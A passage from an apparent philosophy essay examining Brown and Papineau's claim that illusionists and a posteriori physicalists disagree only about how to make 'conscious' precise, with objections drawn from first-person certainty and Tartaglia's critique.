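If Carruthers followed their advice, he would avoid both Barcellos's contradiction and Simon's dilemma. But he would also lose the starting point of the negative argument, and would have to rest his case mainly on the counterfactual test, which he also needs to answer Black.

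### Whether anything physical is conscious

Papineau has more recently defended a view that applies to every adult. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, compare two groups who agree that everything is physical. Illusionists think that consciousness would require features that nothing physical could have, and conclude that nobody is conscious. A posteriori physicalists think that conscious states are physical states, and that people learn this from science, much as they learned that lightning is an electric discharge. Because the two groups agree about what the world contains, Brown and Papineau conclude that the groups disagree only about how to make "conscious" precise. SelfAwarePatterns' *Illusionism and types of physicalism* (2024) calls this a definitional dispute.

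A speaker who points at a shoe and says "that" could mean this shoe, this style of shoe or the leather, so speakers need to associate some description with a word. But as with "whale oil", they do not have to choose between meanings that pick out the same things. Scientists correctly believe that all atoms have nuclei, so they do not have to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means.

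A decision is needed only when such a belief turns out to be false. Early astronomers believed stars were fixed in spheres that carried them around the earth. When later astronomers discovered that the spheres did not exist, they kept the word "star" and dropped the belief. Nineteenth-century physicists believed heat was a fluid called caloric. When they discovered that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, they said that caloric did not exist. Brown and Papineau think earlier usage would have allowed either group to make the opposite choice.

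Most people used to assume that experiences were not physical, so nobody had to decide whether a state must be non-physical to count as "conscious". If everything is physical, the word can be made exact in two ways. On the weak reading, some brain states are conscious. On the strong reading, a conscious state must have features that no physical state could have, so no states are conscious.

Suppose Anna has burned her hand. If everything is physical, "Anna is conscious" is true on the weak reading and false on the strong one, so its truth is unsettled. The same applies to every other adult. If experiences have non-physical features, she is conscious on both readings. Brown and Papineau say that the meaning of "conscious" is unsettled in either case, but that this affects who counts as conscious only if everything is physical.

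Brown and Papineau seem to accept the result about adults. They describe the dispute as being about whether humans and other animals are conscious, and they call the two readings equally admissible. But they seem somewhat reluctant when they discuss cats. They deny that their argument makes it unsettled whether cats are conscious, because a cat might count as conscious on both readings if it met the illusionists' extra requirements. In a purely physical world, neither cats nor people meet those requirements. So on their own physicalist view, "cats are conscious" should be unsettled for the same reason as "Anna is conscious".

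They think choosing the weak reading would be more sensible than saying that nobody is conscious. If everyone made that choice, Anna would be a clear case again, and Papineau's older questions about octopuses and silicon duplicates would remain. Scientists could continue as before, because both groups accept that people can report some brain states and not others. But the choice would be a practical decision about a word and wouldn't show that adults are conscious.

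Brown and Papineau think some disputes in this area are not verbal. One example involves Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. They say it is a real question whether she learns about a new feature of reality when she first sees red, and that we can ask it without using the word "conscious".

Brown and Papineau also consider a population in which some people have non-physical souls and others are purely physical but show all the usual signs of pain and sensation. They argue that nothing in the present meaning of "conscious" implies that only the people with souls would be conscious, so the case does not show that the strong reading is correct. On their view, the people with souls would definitely be conscious, while it would be unsettled whether the others were, although both groups would talk about their experiences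 in the same way.

While her hand hurts, Anna cannot seriously doubt that she feels *this*, and many people will think her certainty refutes the claim that it is unsettled whether she is conscious. Brown and Papineau can reply that illusionists and physicalists both accept that she is in the state she is attending to, but disagree about what the state would need to be like to count as conscious. She can't find that out by feeling her hand. Similarly, a medieval sailor could be certain that there was a bright point in the sky without knowing whether the word "star" required a sphere.

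The comparison with the sailor fails in one respect. If somebody questioned whether the bright point was a star, the sailor could still say that a bright point was there. Anna can try to do the same by giving up the word "conscious" and thinking only "this is happening". But Brown and Papineau treat a word's meaning and the concept behind it alike, and they say the dispute is over what our phenomenal concepts require. On the strong reading, even her private thought would be false.

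If Anna is certain that this is happening but unsure whether it is physical, that is some evidence that being non-physical is not part of what she means by "this". Brown and Papineau themselves say that a strong inclination to believe that experiences are non-physical doesn't make being non-physical part of the concept. So first-person certainty gives some support to the weak reading of phenomenal concepts, even if the public word "conscious" remains unsettled.

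An illusionist can try to explain the certainty away. Brown and Papineau mention Kammerer's proposal that the way people think about minds prevents them from thinking that they only seem to have an experience. If he is right, Anna would be just as certain even if she had no phenomenal experience, so her certainty is not conclusive, though this does not show that she is mistaken.

Someone who is certain of being conscious in the strong sense can instead conclude that not everything is physical. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with illusionists that if everything is physical, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, but he rejects physicalism. He argues that physicalist illusionism leaves our judgements about consciousness without any rational basis. He also thinks it undermines what we need to explain how people came to conceive of the world as physical. If people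 believe in physics because of their observations, and observations are experiences, then a physicalist who denies that experiences exist may have no evidence for physicalism.

Brown and Papineau could answer that a scientist who reads a thermometer is in a state that she can report, remember and reason from, and that she is in this state on either reading of "conscious". If such states can provide evidence, physicalists still have evidence whichever reading they choose. A critic may insist that evidence requires experience in the strong sense. If so, a posteriori physicalists have the same problem as illusionists, since on Brown and Papineau's account the two groups believe in exactly the same states.
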